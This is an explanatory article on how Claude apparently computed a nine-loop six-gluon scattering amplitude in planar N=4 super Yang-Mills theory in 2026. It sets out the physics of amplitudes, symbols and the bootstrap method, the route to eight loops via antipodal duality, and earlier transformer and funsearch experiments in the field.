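# "It Got to My Field": a physicist's challenge to AI companies and the nine-loop calculation of 2026

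## What happened, and the physics needed to follow it

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a calculation in theoretical particle physics that its language model, Claude, had carried out with little human help. Claude calculated the six-particle scattering amplitude at nine loops in planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory that describes the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that particles interact in a given way, and the loop order is the level of precision of the calculation. The previous record was eight loops. The work began with *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a post published on 7 August on the blog 4 gravitons. In it, the physicist turned science writer Matt von Hippel wrote that AI companies who wanted to impress people like him should solve one of the big outstanding problems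 of his old field with the computing power an academic can get. He included the nine-loop amplitude among those problems. Staff at Anthropic read the post. As the mathematical physicist Peter Woit recounts in *Some HEP-TH News*, they gave Claude the problem in a one-sentence prompt, told it to keep going, and on 1 September sent the result to Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, whose group held the record. Dixon confirmed it. On 25 September von Hippel told the story in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a paid guest post for Anthropic, and in *It Got to My Field* on his own blog.

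Von Hippel had worked on this very amplitude. He spent three years at the Perimeter Institute in Canada and then, as he wrote on 4 gravitons at the time, took a three-year post at the Niels Bohr International Academy in Copenhagen. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory...* (2019), which he wrote with Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues, took the six-particle amplitude to seven loops for the simplest arrangement of the particles' spins and to six loops for the next simplest. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), also lists him as a co-author of the five-loop paper of 2016. He has since left research and is now a freelance science writer who contributes to Quanta Magazine, among other outlets, and publishes a blog post every week. Anthropic paid him for the guest post. By his own account, he signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement,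 accepted only light edits, and charged roughly the middle of what he earns for journalism.

### Amplitudes, diagrams and loops

Two gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can collide and produce four gluons. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for such an outcome. They come from the amplitude, a function of the particles' momenta and spins whose squared magnitude gives the probability that the gluons leave in particular directions with particular energies. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva count collisions and compare the counts with predictions that theorists calculate from amplitudes. A mismatch could point to undiscovered particles.

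For realistic theories nobody knows how to write the amplitude down exactly. Physicists approximate it by a series in the coupling $g$, a number that measures how strongly the particles interact. Leaving out an overall factor, the series looks like this:

$$A = A^{(0)} + g^2 A^{(1)} + g^4 A^{(2)} + g^6 A^{(3)} + \dots$$

When $g$ is small, each term usually matters less than the one before. The standard way to find the terms is to use Feynman diagrams, drawings in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. Fixed rules turn each diagram into a mathematical expression. Physicists draw every diagram with the right particles going in and coming out, apply the rules, and add up the results.

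The diagrams for $A^{(0)}$ branch like trees. Those for $A^{(1)}$ contain one closed loop, those for $A^{(2)}$ contain two, and so on, hence the term "loop order". Loops make the calculation hard because any amount of momentum can circulate around them, whereas in a tree, conservation of momentum fixes the momentum along every line. The physicist has to integrate over all the possibilities, with four variables for each loop (one for energy and three for momentum), so a nine-loop diagram calls for an integral over 36 variables.

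A small case gives an idea of what comes out. Dixon (2026), in *AI for Theory Data*, a talk at Michigan State University, used the process in which two gluons turn into a Higgs boson and a gluon. One of its one-loop diagrams yields a function called the dilogarithm:

$$\mathrm{Li}_2(x) = -\int_0^x \frac{dt}{t}\,\ln(1-t)$$

The logarithm inside is itself an integral, so this is one integration nested in another. At $L$ loops, functions with up to $2L$ nested integrations appear, so a nine-loop calculation can involve as many as eighteen.

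In a typical theory, the number of diagrams grows factorially with the number of loops. Going from eight loops to nine multiplies it by roughly nine, going from nine to ten multiplies it by roughly ten, and so on. In the planar theory of the nine-loop calculation, the growth is only exponential, so each added loop multiplies the number by about the same factor. Each integral also gets harder as loops are added. Researchers usually use relations among the integrals to reduce them to a smaller set, rather than doing them one by one. This requires solving very large systems of linear equations for many choices of the momenta, until there are enough results to reconstruct the full formula. According to Dixon, most of the computing in precision work goes into this reduction.

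Von Hippel's challenge rested on this growth, which occurs in the known methods but has not been shown to be unavoidable. In his 4 gravitons report on Amplitudes 2026, the field's yearly conference, von Hippel describes a theorem by Michael Borinsky that gives a way to compute certain classes of amplitudes in time that grows only polynomially with the loop order, even though the number of diagrams grows factorially. Von Hippel was impressed by the examples but doubted that the technique would work for the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles.

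Physicists do these difficult calculations because the first terms of the series alone can give a badly wrong prediction. Dixon's slides show that the predicted rate at which the LHC produces Higgs bosons from pairs of gluons rises by a factor of two or three between the first approximation and the third round of corrections.

### How many loops physicists have reached

Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*. The five-loop case is presumably the magnetism of the electron, where the answer is a single number rather than a function of many momenta, so loop order alone is a rough guide to difficulty. In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, Dixon said the state of the art for the Higgs-and-gluon process was three loops, even with simplifying assumptions.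 According to von Hippel's conference report, calculations for gravitational waves have reached around four loops, and one speaker estimated that LHC predictions accurate to one per cent will probably need three.

In planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory, Dixon's group had calculated the six-particle amplitude at eight loops. The fairest comparison is with the amplitudes for six massless particles in QCD, where two loops is the frontier.

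The gap between two and eight loops reflects a difference in method as well as the toy theory's simplicity. McLeod (2020), in *Planar N = 4 at High Loops and Large Multiplicity*, notes that even in this theory the last amplitude anyone computed by direct integration was the six-particle one at two loops. Everything above that came from other methods, chiefly the bootstrap, in which physicists write down every function the amplitude could be and remove those that break known physical conditions. The toy theory is simple enough for the bootstrap to work to very high order, but so far QCD mostly is not.

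### A theory that does not describe nature

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the first Yang-Mills theory in 1954. In such a theory, the particles that carry a force can also act on one another, as gluons do. QCD is a Yang-Mills theory with gluons and quarks. Dixon explains that N=4 super Yang-Mills replaces the quarks with four kinds of gluino, which are partners of the gluon, and adds six kinds of spinless particles called scalars. Supersymmetry, a symmetry that exchanges particles of different spin, relates all of these so tightly that they behave almost like a single particle. "N=4" refers to the number of supersymmetries, which is the largest possible in a theory of this sort without gravity.

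No experiment has found gluinos or these scalars. A more basic difference from nature is that the coupling in N=4 super Yang-Mills is the same at every distance, whereas the strong force gets weaker at short distances. This makes calculations easier, because the infinities that come from very high momenta in the loops disappear.

The planar limit is a further simplification. Gluons carry a charge called colour, which comes in three varieties in nature. The planar limit lets the number of colours $N_c$ go to infinity while holding $g^2 = g_{YM}^2 N_c/(16\pi^2)$ fixed, where $g_{YM}$ is the original coupling. The contributions of diagrams with crossing lines then vanish, leaving only diagrams that can be drawn flat on a sheet of paper. In a flat diagram the outgoing particles have a fixed order around the edge, and that order brings an extra symmetry.

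As for why anyone studies such a theory, the oldest reason is that amplitudes often come out far simpler than the diagrams behind them, and a simple theory is the best place to find out why. Von Hippel traces the field, in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), to two physicists who some forty years ago hoped to turn pages of messy algebra into a "theorist's delight". They were Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, and they succeeded. A gluon's spin points either along its motion (positive helicity) or against it (negative). If one counts every particle as outgoing, the tree amplitude vanishes for ordinary momenta when fewer than two gluons have negative helicity. The first case that survives, with exactly two negative ones, has the name maximally helicity violating, or MHV. For any number $n$ of gluons, with $i$ and $j$ the negative ones, the sum of all the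 tree diagrams collapses to

$$A^{(0)} = \frac{\langle ij\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\cdots\langle n1\rangle}$$

where each bracket is a number that depends only on the momenta of the two gluons named in it.

Planar N=4 results carry over to the real world only in a limited way. In the Higgs-and-gluon process, the most complicated part of the QCD answer, the part with the full $2L$ nested integrations, matches the answer in planar N=4. Von Hippel writes that he once dreamed of bootstrapping QCD amplitudes, but as he understands it, the people now doing so get only that most complicated part, for amplitudes that others had already computed. Woit sees no practical application for a nine-loop amplitude. He reports that the motive is an idea long promoted by the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed, that results like this may inspire a new definition of the theory in terms of geometry.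 Woit does not know whether the nine-loop result helps with that.

### Why six particles

Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov proposed a formula for amplitudes in planar N=4, the BDS ansatz, which accounts for the infinities that massless particles cause at low energy. For four and five particles, it turned out to give the complete amplitude at every loop order, so there is nothing left to compute in those cases.

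The extra symmetry of the planar limit explains this. Since the particles have a fixed order, one can lay their momenta end to end as the sides of a closed polygon, with corners $x_1, x_2, \dots$ such that $p_i = x_i - x_{i+1}$. The theory has a symmetry, dual conformal symmetry, that moves and stretches this polygon. Any part of the amplitude that the BDS ansatz misses can depend only on combinations of distances that the symmetry leaves alone. These are the cross ratios, in which two squared distances stand over two others. Neighbouring corners are no use for building them, because the particles are massless and the squared distance between neighbours is therefore zero. A square or a pentagon has too few distances left over to form even one cross ratio. A hexagon has enough for three, called $u$, $v$ and $w$. The first is

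$$u = \frac{x_{46}^2\,x_{13}^2}{x_{36}^2\,x_{14}^2}$$

Here $x_{13}^2$ is the squared distance between corners 1 and 3, which equals $(p_1+p_2)^2$, and so on. Moving every label one corner round the hexagon turns $u$ into $v$, and doing it again gives $w$. Six massless particles would ordinarily need eight variables, but the symmetry reduces that to three.

For the MHV case, the amplitude is then the BDS ansatz multiplied by $\exp(R_6(u,v,w))$, and the only unknown is the remainder function $R_6$. Caron-Huot and colleagues expect $R_6$ at $L$ loops to consist only of functions with exactly $2L$ nested integrations, multiplied by constants. Six particles allow only two other helicity arrangements. One is the mirror image of MHV and adds nothing new. The other, next-to-MHV, needs further functions and is harder. The eight-loop record of 2023 was for MHV.

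### A language model that works for days

A language model such as Claude writes text, including computer programs. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a computer to run its code and feeding the output, including error messages, back to it as input for its next step. This cycle can repeat thousands of times without human intervention. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes an internal Anthropic model that worked this way for 11 days, largely unsupervised, and turned the proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of computer-checkable code. Anthropic's staff used Claude Science, the company's product for scientific work, with the model Fable 5.1 for the nine-loop amplitude. According to ITHome, the company released that model to the public on 1 September, the day Dixon received the result.

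## How physicists reached eight loops, 2011 to 2023

Physicists used the bootstrap to extend the six-particle amplitude from two loops to eight. The method works because theorists know a good deal about the answer before they calculate it. McLeod, Capuano and colleagues (2026), in *The Disordered Universe 2025*, list the inputs: the types of function that can appear, their symmetries, their analytic and number-theoretic properties, and the amplitude's behaviour in limits where physicists can calculate it by other means. Some of these inputs are well established and others are educated guesses. Physicists put an unknown coefficient in front of every function that could contribute, then impose conditions until one candidate remains. They use any leftover conditions as tests.

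### Functions as words

A function's weight is the number of nested integrations in it, so the $L$-loop functions have weight $2L$. Formulas written with these functions soon become unmanageable. Dixon and Liu estimate in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (2023) that the seven-loop amplitude might need around a billion terms. Physicists therefore work with the symbol, a shorthand that Goncharov, Spradlin, Vergu and Volovich introduced to the subject in 2010.

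The symbol comes from differentiating a function over and over. Suppose that

$$dF = \sum_{\phi} F^{\phi}\, d\ln\phi$$

where the sum runs over a short fixed list of expressions $\phi$, the letters, and each $F^{\phi}$ has one integration fewer than $F$. Differentiating each $F^{\phi}$ in the same way, and continuing until only numbers are left, gives a set of words. The letter from the first differentiation stands at the right-hand end of its word, and the number at the bottom is the word's coefficient. The dilogarithm is a short case. Since $d\,\mathrm{Li}_2(x) = -\ln(1-x)\, d\ln x$, its symbol is the single word $-(1-x)\otimes x$. Letters behave like logarithms, so $(xy)\otimes z$ splits into $x\otimes z + y\otimes z$, and a square at any position comes out as a factor of two. The symbol leaves out constants such as $\pi^2$ that multiply simpler functions. Physicists have to restore these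 at the end.

The alphabet for the six-particle amplitude has nine letters. Six of them are the cross ratios and one minus the cross ratios. From here on the cross ratios carry hats, as $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$, to keep them apart from similar variables below. The other three letters, $y_u$, $y_v$ and $y_w$, contain the square root of

$$\Delta = (\hat u+\hat v+\hat w-1)^2 - 4\hat u\hat v\hat w$$

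A mirror reflection of the momenta turns each $y$ into $1/y$ and leaves the other six letters alone.

A simpler relative of the amplitude needs only six letters. In a form factor an operator, which stands in for an outside particle such as the Higgs boson, produces the gluons. With three gluons and total momentum $q$, the answer depends on $u = (p_1+p_2)^2/q^2$ and the two similar ratios $v$ and $w$. These add up to 1, so only two of them are independent. The letters are

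$$a=\frac{u}{vw},\quad b=\frac{v}{wu},\quad c=\frac{w}{uv},\quad d=\frac{1-u}{u},\quad e=\frac{1-v}{v},\quad f=\frac{1-w}{w}$$

### One loop by hand

After physicists divide out the part with the infinities, the one-loop form factor is $2\,\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/u)$ plus the same expression in $v$ and in $w$. The first dilogarithm has the symbol $u^2\otimes d$. Because $bc = 1/u^2$, that equals $-b\otimes d - c\otimes d$. The other two work the same way, and the whole symbol has six terms, as Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2022) give it in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops*:

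$$-\left(a\otimes e + a\otimes f + b\otimes d + b\otimes f + c\otimes d + c\otimes e\right)$$

Now suppose nobody knew the formula. Six letters make 36 two-letter words. Causality restricts where the function can have branch cuts, so every word must begin with $a$, $b$ or $c$, which leaves 18. Every word must also end in $d$, $e$ or $f$, which leaves nine. *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM* (Dixon, 2025) reports that twelve ordered pairs of letters never appear next to each other. Three of those pairs, $a\otimes d$, $b\otimes e$ and $c\otimes f$, are among the nine, and removing them leaves the correct six words.

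Their coefficients still have to come from somewhere. A genuine function has the same mixed second derivative whichever variable comes first, and most combinations of words fail this requirement, called integrability. Here it amounts to one linear equation,

$$k_{bd}-k_{cd}+k_{ce}-k_{ae}+k_{af}-k_{bf}=0$$

where $k_{bd}$ is the coefficient of $b\otimes d$, and so on. The form factor also stays the same when the three gluons trade places. Such exchanges can turn any of the six words into any other, so all six coefficients are equal, and equal coefficients satisfy the equation. The only unknown left is an overall factor, and one known value of the function settles it.

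At higher loops the same steps require a computer. The table compares the number of possible words with the number of terms in the actual form factor, using counts from *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors* (Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues, 2021).

| Loops | Possible words | Terms in the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 636 |
| 4 | 1,679,616 | 11,208 |
| 5 | 60,466,176 | 263,880 |
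| 6 | 2,176,782,336 | 4,916,466 |
| 7 | 78,364,164,096 | 92,954,568 |
| 8 | 2,821,109,907,456 | 1,671,656,292 |

At nine loops each word has eighteen letters. A six-letter alphabet gives $6^{18}$ possible words, about $10^{14}$, and the amplitude's nine-letter alphabet gives $9^{18}$, about $1.5\times 10^{17}$. No computer could handle a separate unknown for each. The conditions reduce the number of unknowns by removing some words and relating the coefficients of the rest. At six loops the form factor has more than two billion possible words, but only 34,219 independent combinations meet the basic conditions on letters, neighbours, integrability and branch cuts, and a further restriction that physicists observed at lower loops.

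### The conditions on the amplitude

The six-particle amplitude follows similar rules, whose origins are better understood. The first letter of each word must be one of the cross ratios, again because of where branch cuts can appear. Supersymmetry allows only six combinations of letters at the end of a word. The amplitude must also take known values in several limits. When two neighbouring particles become parallel, six particles effectively become five. The BDS ansatz is complete for five particles, so the remainder function $R_6$ must vanish in this limit. In the multi-Regge limit, the outgoing particles fly apart with very different speeds along the beam, and physicists can predict the amplitude by other methods.

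More detailed data come from the pentagon operator product expansion, or POPE, which describes the amplitude near the parallel limit. In planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory, the amplitude is equivalent to a quantity defined on the polygon formed by the momenta. Near the limit, physicists can picture this polygon as a tube of flux with excitations travelling along it, and they know the excitations' energies and momenta at any coupling strength. The expansion is a series in a small variable $T$. Its first-order term comes from a single excitation, and later terms involve bound states or several excitations at once.

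Caron-Huot and colleagues recorded how many unknowns remained in the MHV amplitude as they imposed these conditions one by one. The numbers below leave out a few unknowns in an overall normalization constant.

| After imposing | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conditions on the functions | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | 3,692 |
| Symmetry | 22 | 66 | 197 | 567 |
| Last letter | 11 | 30 | 85 | 236 |
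| Parallel limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Multi-Regge limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| POPE, first order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| POPE, second order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic conditions remove most of the possibilities before the table begins. At six loops, nine letters can form 282 billion twelve-letter words, but the table starts at 3,692 functions. The main work is constructing those functions and finding how each behaves in every limit.

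### Exact answers from remainders

Each condition is a set of linear equations. Physicists need the exact solution, not rounded decimals, because the next step may depend on whether some combination is exactly zero. A computer solves the equations by subtracting multiples of one from another, and in a large system with exact fractions, the numerators and denominators can become extremely long during the calculation.

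The remedy is to calculate modulo a prime number $p$, keeping only the remainder of every number on division by $p$. Every number then stays below $p$, and because $p$ is prime, division by anything other than zero still works. For example, the equation $3x = 2$ modulo 101 has the solution $x = 68$, because $3\times 68 = 204$ leaves a remainder of 2. To recover the fraction, one multiplies 68 by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the remainder is small. The remainders are 68, 35 and 2, so three times the unknown is 2, and the fraction is $2/3$. No other fraction with numerator and denominator of at most seven gives 68. A second prime provides a check, since the solution modulo 103 is 35, which also leads back to $2/3$.

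Real calculations use much larger primes to recover longer fractions. In December 2025, Dixon reported a system of 602,485 unknowns at eight loops for a form factor related to the three-gluon one but with a different operator. One ten-digit prime was enough to recover every coefficient. Each equation also involves only a few of the unknowns, and specialised software takes advantage of this sparsity.

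### From three loops to seven

Dixon, Drummond and Henn took the first step with this method in *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon* (2011). Their new idea was to assume that the nine letters of the two-loop answer would be enough at three loops. This guess has held at every later loop order. In 2013 Dixon and Drummond, with von Hippel and Jeffrey Pennington, published the three-loop remainder function, and the four-loop one followed in 2014. All these calculations needed some data from outside sources, such as the POPE.

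*Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations* (2016), by Caron-Huot, Dixon, McLeod and von Hippel, reached five loops. Steinmann had published the relations in 1960, but amplitude researchers had made little use of them. When the paper appeared, von Hippel explained on 4 gravitons that a diagram cannot take two mutually exclusive shapes at once, so if three of the particles are going one way, they cannot also be going another. In the symbol, with $\hat a = \hat u/(\hat v\hat w)$ and $\hat b = \hat v/(\hat w\hat u)$, this means $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ cannot be the first two letters of a word. Caron-Huot, whom the others had brought in to look at a different symmetry, noticed that the relations applied. Calculations that had taken the group months then took him a week.

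Even in the group's new, more efficient notation, the files still grew quickly, from about 20 kilobytes for the two-loop functions to 500 kilobytes at three loops, 15 megabytes at four and 300 megabytes at five. *Heptagons from the Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap* (2016) also used the relations to find the symbol of the seven-particle MHV amplitude at four loops.

The five-loop calculation needed no outside data, because every condition it used was either a general rule or a consequence of lower loops. Von Hippel hoped that this would let physicists calculate the amplitude exactly, for any strength of the force, without working loop by loop. But the six-loop MHV amplitude needed outside data again.

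For six and seven loops, Caron-Huot and colleagues used two new principles. The first was that the Steinmann relations hold at every position in a word, not only at the beginning, a generalization that the review *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020) calls the extended Steinmann relations. The second was the coaction principle, a rule from number theory that restricts the constants that can appear alongside the functions. These principles narrowed the search enough to make six loops feasible, but left the coefficient of one function undetermined. This function, which they named $Z$, vanishes in the parallel limit, in the multi-Regge limit and at first order in the POPE. No such function exists at five loops or below. To fix its coefficient, they had to use the contribution of a bound state of two gluons at second order in the POPE.

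A similar function appeared at seven loops, where the POPE was harder to use, so the group looked instead at the origin, the point where all three cross ratios go to zero. Through six loops, the remainder function had grown there only as the square of logarithms, while the unwanted function grew far faster. The group assumed that the remainder function would keep growing this slowly, used that assumption to fix the unwanted function's coefficient, and later confirmed the choice with POPE data.

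Such assumptions can be wrong. Based on the first four loops, researchers had conjectured a relation between the MHV amplitude and the next-to-MHV amplitude at one loop lower. The relation held at five loops but failed at six, where relying on it would have given $Z$ the wrong coefficient.

### Eight loops for a simpler quantity

The next advance came from the three-gluon form factor. Sever, Tumanov and Wilhelm had adapted the operator product expansion to form factors, which supplied the data near the parallel limit. Dixon, McLeod and Wilhelm used it to reach five loops in 2020. With Gürdoğan, they then reached six, seven and eight.

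Much of this progress came from empirical observation. Dixon and colleagues noticed that from the answer at $L$ loops they could read off all the relations among the last $L$ letters of its words, and then use them at the next loop order. For the last seven letters, the relations leave only 155 independent endings. They also found it more efficient to build the words from both ends. They constructed a space of beginnings and a space of endings, then imposed the rules for neighbouring letters across the join. This step, which they call sewing, was the most demanding part of the computation.

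At eight loops, only 191 unknowns remained after the researchers had imposed symmetry and the rules for endings. A condition on the function's discontinuities reduced these to 164, and the parallel limit reduced them to six. The first terms of the operator product expansion fixed those six. The seven-loop calculation had needed more of this expansion, probably because the seven-loop answer had revealed an unusually large number of new rules for endings. The compressed eight-loop symbol takes up 154 megabytes.

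### Antipodal duality

After finishing the eight-loop form factor, the same four researchers noticed that it was related to the six-particle amplitude. They first saw the relation along a single line in the space of momenta. Its name, antipodal duality, comes from the antipode, a mathematical operation that reverses the letters of each word. To go from the form factor to the amplitude, one reverses every word and then translates the letters:

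$$a\to\hat d,\quad b\to\hat e,\quad c\to\hat f,\qquad d\to\sqrt{\hat a},\quad e\to\sqrt{\hat b},\quad f\to\sqrt{\hat c}$$

The letters with hats are defined the same way as those without, but in terms of the cross ratios. The antipode also multiplies a word by $-1$ for each letter, but these words have even length, so the signs cancel.

The one-loop symbol shows how this works. Reversing the term $-a\otimes e$ gives $-e\otimes a$, and translating that gives $-\sqrt{\hat b}\otimes\hat d$. The square root becomes a factor of one half, so the result is $-\tfrac12\,\hat b\otimes\hat d$. Treating all six terms this way gives the symbol of $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/\hat u)+\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/\hat v)+\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/\hat w)$, the finite part of the one-loop amplitude.

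The form factor depends on two variables and the amplitude on three, so the duality cannot give the whole amplitude. It applies on the surface $\Delta = 0$, which is two-dimensional. A point on this surface corresponds to a point in the form factor's variables through

$$\hat u = \frac{vw}{(1-v)(1-w)}$$

and the two similar equations for $\hat v$ and $\hat w$. On the surface the momenta of the six particles lie in a three-dimensional part of spacetime, so a mirror reflection changes nothing. The letters $y_u$, $y_v$ and $y_w$ all equal 1 there. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so every word that contains one of them drops out, and six letters remain on each side.

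Dixon and colleagues checked the duality through seven loops, the highest order at which the amplitude was then known. The symbol has some 93 million terms at seven loops, so the match can hardly be a coincidence. It also holds for constants that the symbol misses, except in terms that contain $i\pi$, where the antipode is not defined. Nobody has derived the duality from physics. The beginning of a word describes the function's discontinuities and the end describes its derivatives, so reversing the word exchanges two things with no obvious connection. The researchers called the antipode's appearance "doubly bizarre".

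The duality did explain an earlier puzzle, which was why the form factor has forbidden pairs that look like Steinmann relations even though the physics behind those relations does not apply to it. Under the duality, the rule that $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are never neighbours in the amplitude becomes the rule that $d$ and $e$ are never neighbours in the form factor. Later work traced the duality to a larger one, which relates a four-particle form factor to itself and is also unexplained.

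### Lifting the answer off the surface

At this point the form factor was known to one more loop than the amplitude. Dixon and Liu used the duality to calculate the amplitude to the same number of loops. They first had to reverse a symbol of 1,671,656,292 terms, which they did in parts because it was too unwieldy to write out in full. Counting the terms again on the amplitude side gave the same total.

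This gave them the symbol of the eight-loop amplitude on the surface. To extend it to all three variables, they had to put back the words that contain $y$ letters. They had a complete list of the functions for the six-particle amplitude only up to weight 11, whereas the eight-loop amplitude has weight 16, so they worked with its fifth derivatives. They had 424 candidates for independent fifth derivatives. The duality fully determined 108 of these, and the rules for neighbouring letters connected them to the other 316. Solving for all 316 at once would have involved 236,175 unknowns, so Dixon and Liu solved for them in layers, according to where the $y$ letters stood. For the last and largest layer, which had 58,128 unknowns, they worked modulo several primes. Almost all the resulting fractions had denominators that divided one common number, so they could multiply by that number and look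 for whole numbers. The exceptions all belonged to 33 functions, which they could identify in advance from the seven-loop results, and they solved for those coefficients directly.

Three unknowns were left, all belonging to functions like $Z$, which vanish everywhere on the surface, so the duality could not fix them. By then theorists had a prediction for the amplitude at the origin to all loop orders, and it fixed two of the three. The last was fixed when Dixon and Liu restored the constants that the symbol leaves out. That step began with another 53,033 unknowns. Symmetry, the rules for neighbours, the parallel limit and the origin fixed all but two of them. Dixon and Liu determined one by requiring the full function to obey the same relations as its symbol, and the other with a single term of the POPE.

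The result then agreed with independent predictions in the multi-Regge limit, near the parallel limit and in two other special configurations. These tests matter because the calculation had assumed the duality at a loop order where nobody had checked it. If the duality had failed at eight loops, the equations would probably have had no solution, or one that disagreed with the predictions.

### What stood in the way of nine loops

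This method needs the form factor at the same loop order, and nobody had it at nine loops. The eight-loop symbol is about 18 times as long as the seven-loop one, so a nine-loop symbol would probably have around 30 billion terms. (Researchers had meanwhile begun using the shorter symbols to train transformers, the neural networks behind language models.) Sewing, already the hardest step, would also grow. But the eight-loop answer had revealed many new rules for the endings of words, and Dixon and colleagues expected in 2022 that nine loops would need no more data from the operator product expansion than eight had.

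Extending the answer beyond the surface would also be harder. The nine-loop amplitude has weight 18, but the list of functions stops at weight 11, so physicists would have to work with seventh derivatives or add to the list. The number of functions that vanish on the surface also grows. Before imposing symmetry, Dixon and Liu found none through weight 10, one at weight 12, three at weight 14 and nine at weight 16. If the number tripled again, there would be 27 at weight 18, and the duality could not fix any of their coefficients.

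Most of these obstacles came from the size of the calculation, and none clearly required a new physical principle. The main uncertainty was whether the duality would still hold at nine loops, but physicists could test it using the same limits they had used at eight.

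## AI in scattering amplitudes before the challenge, 2024 to July 2026

Dixon and Wilhelm were trying machine learning on high loop orders well before anyone asked Claude for a nine-loop calculation. With computer scientists at Meta and other physicists, they trained transformers on the symbol of the three-gluon form factor. *Transforming the Bootstrap* (Cai, Merz and colleagues, 2024) explains the motive. In the ordinary bootstrap, the numbers of unknowns and equations each grow by a factor of about four per loop, so the computation needed to generate and solve the equations grows by a factor of at least sixteen. Cai, Merz and colleagues expected the method to become infeasible beyond about nine loops.

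### Transformers trained on symbols

A symbol suits a transformer because it is a list of words, each with a whole-number coefficient. The researchers trained networks to take a word, such as the twelve letters of a six-loop term, and produce its coefficient, sign first. The networks had between 4.5 million and 245 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, and were trained only on symbols.

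Telling zero coefficients from non-zero ones was easy. At six loops, a network got 99.97 per cent of its test cases right after training on about 6 per cent of the symbol. Most of those zeros follow from simple rules about first letters, last letters and forbidden neighbours. Predicting the non-zero coefficients took larger networks and more data. The best network trained on 98 per cent of the non-zero terms at six loops and correctly predicted 99.3 per cent of the held-out terms. At seven loops, the researchers used a compressed symbol that has 7.3 million terms instead of 93 million and leaves out many of the easy relations. Training on 3 million of those terms still gave about 95 per cent accuracy.

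The networks learned the sizes of the coefficients before the signs. For a long stretch of the six-loop training, they got more than 95 per cent of the sizes right but did no better than chance on the signs. Even then, they usually gave the same sign to two coefficients that should be equal, whether or not that sign was correct. They had evidently learned some relations between terms before they could predict the terms.

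All these tests involved filling gaps in an answer that physicists already had. When the researchers trained a network on five loops and tested it on six, it got at most 3 per cent right, and some of its outputs were not numbers. The words are longer at six loops and the coefficients are larger. Wilhelm (2024), in *Using Transformers to Compute Scattering Amplitudes*, described predicting the next loop as "extrapolation, not interpolation" and noted that any accuracy below 100 per cent would require error correction. At six loops, an accuracy of 99.3 per cent across the whole symbol would leave some 34,000 wrong coefficients.

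Another of the group's experiments came closer to linking one loop order to the next. Striking two letters from a twelve-letter word, which can be done in 66 ways, leaves a ten-letter word with a coefficient in the five-loop symbol. The researchers gave a network those 66 five-loop coefficients, without the six-loop word, and it predicted the six-loop coefficient correctly 98.1 per cent of the time. It did as well with only the 21 coefficients for which the struck letters were at most two places apart. Shuffling the 66 coefficients lowered the accuracy only to 95.2 per cent, and keeping only their signs lowered it to 93.3 per cent. But when the researchers kept only the signs and also sorted them, accuracy fell to 0.8 per cent.

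This suggests that a formula may connect the two loop orders, though Cai and colleagues could not extract one. The network also had to train on hundreds of thousands of six-loop coefficients, so the method could not produce a symbol that nobody had computed.

By the time of Dixon's talk in April 2026, the group had changed its approach. Physicists do not know most of the symbol at the next loop order, but they do know the linear relations it must satisfy, so the group was now training networks on the relations. It also had a stock of coefficients that follow a pattern at every loop order. For example, take the word that starts with $a$ and continues with nothing but $f$. If one normalizes the symbol so that every one-loop coefficient is $-2$, the coefficients of this word run $-2, 8, -96, 1920, -53760, \dots$, which fits

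$$c_L = (-2)^L\,\frac{[2(L-1)]!}{(L-1)!}$$

People had found most of these patterns, but a program that searches for formulas to fit data found some they had missed. Dixon also pointed out that physicists had enough relations to check any symbol an AI model might propose. On his slide, he called this a "challenge to the AI community", four months before von Hippel issued his own.

### Choosing equations for Feynman integrals

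Von Hippel had used a language model himself in what he calls his final research paper, *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning* (von Hippel and Wilhelm, 2025). He and Wilhelm tried to speed up the reduction of many Feynman integrals to a few. The reduction uses equations from integration by parts. The integral of a total derivative is zero, and writing out the derivative gives a linear equation between integrals that contain the same factors raised to different powers. The equation holds for any powers, so a program has to pick particular choices, called seeds, each of which adds equations to the system. The program cannot finish the reduction with too few seeds and wastes time with too many. Nobody knows the best selection in general, and current applications can take hundreds of thousands of processor hours.

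Von Hippel and Wilhelm tested a two-loop integral from a family that reduces to 16 basic integrals. The crudest selection rule needs 14,588 seeds for it, an older refinement needs 2,148, and the experts' best rule needs 92. They started from the older refinement and used a method called funsearch. In each round, a small language model reads two short programs that select seeds and writes a third. The computer tests the new program, and the better programs serve as examples in later rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the best program needed 214 seeds. After another 1,400, it needed 92, and its rule was equivalent to the experts'. A further 1,400 rounds reduced the number to 88.

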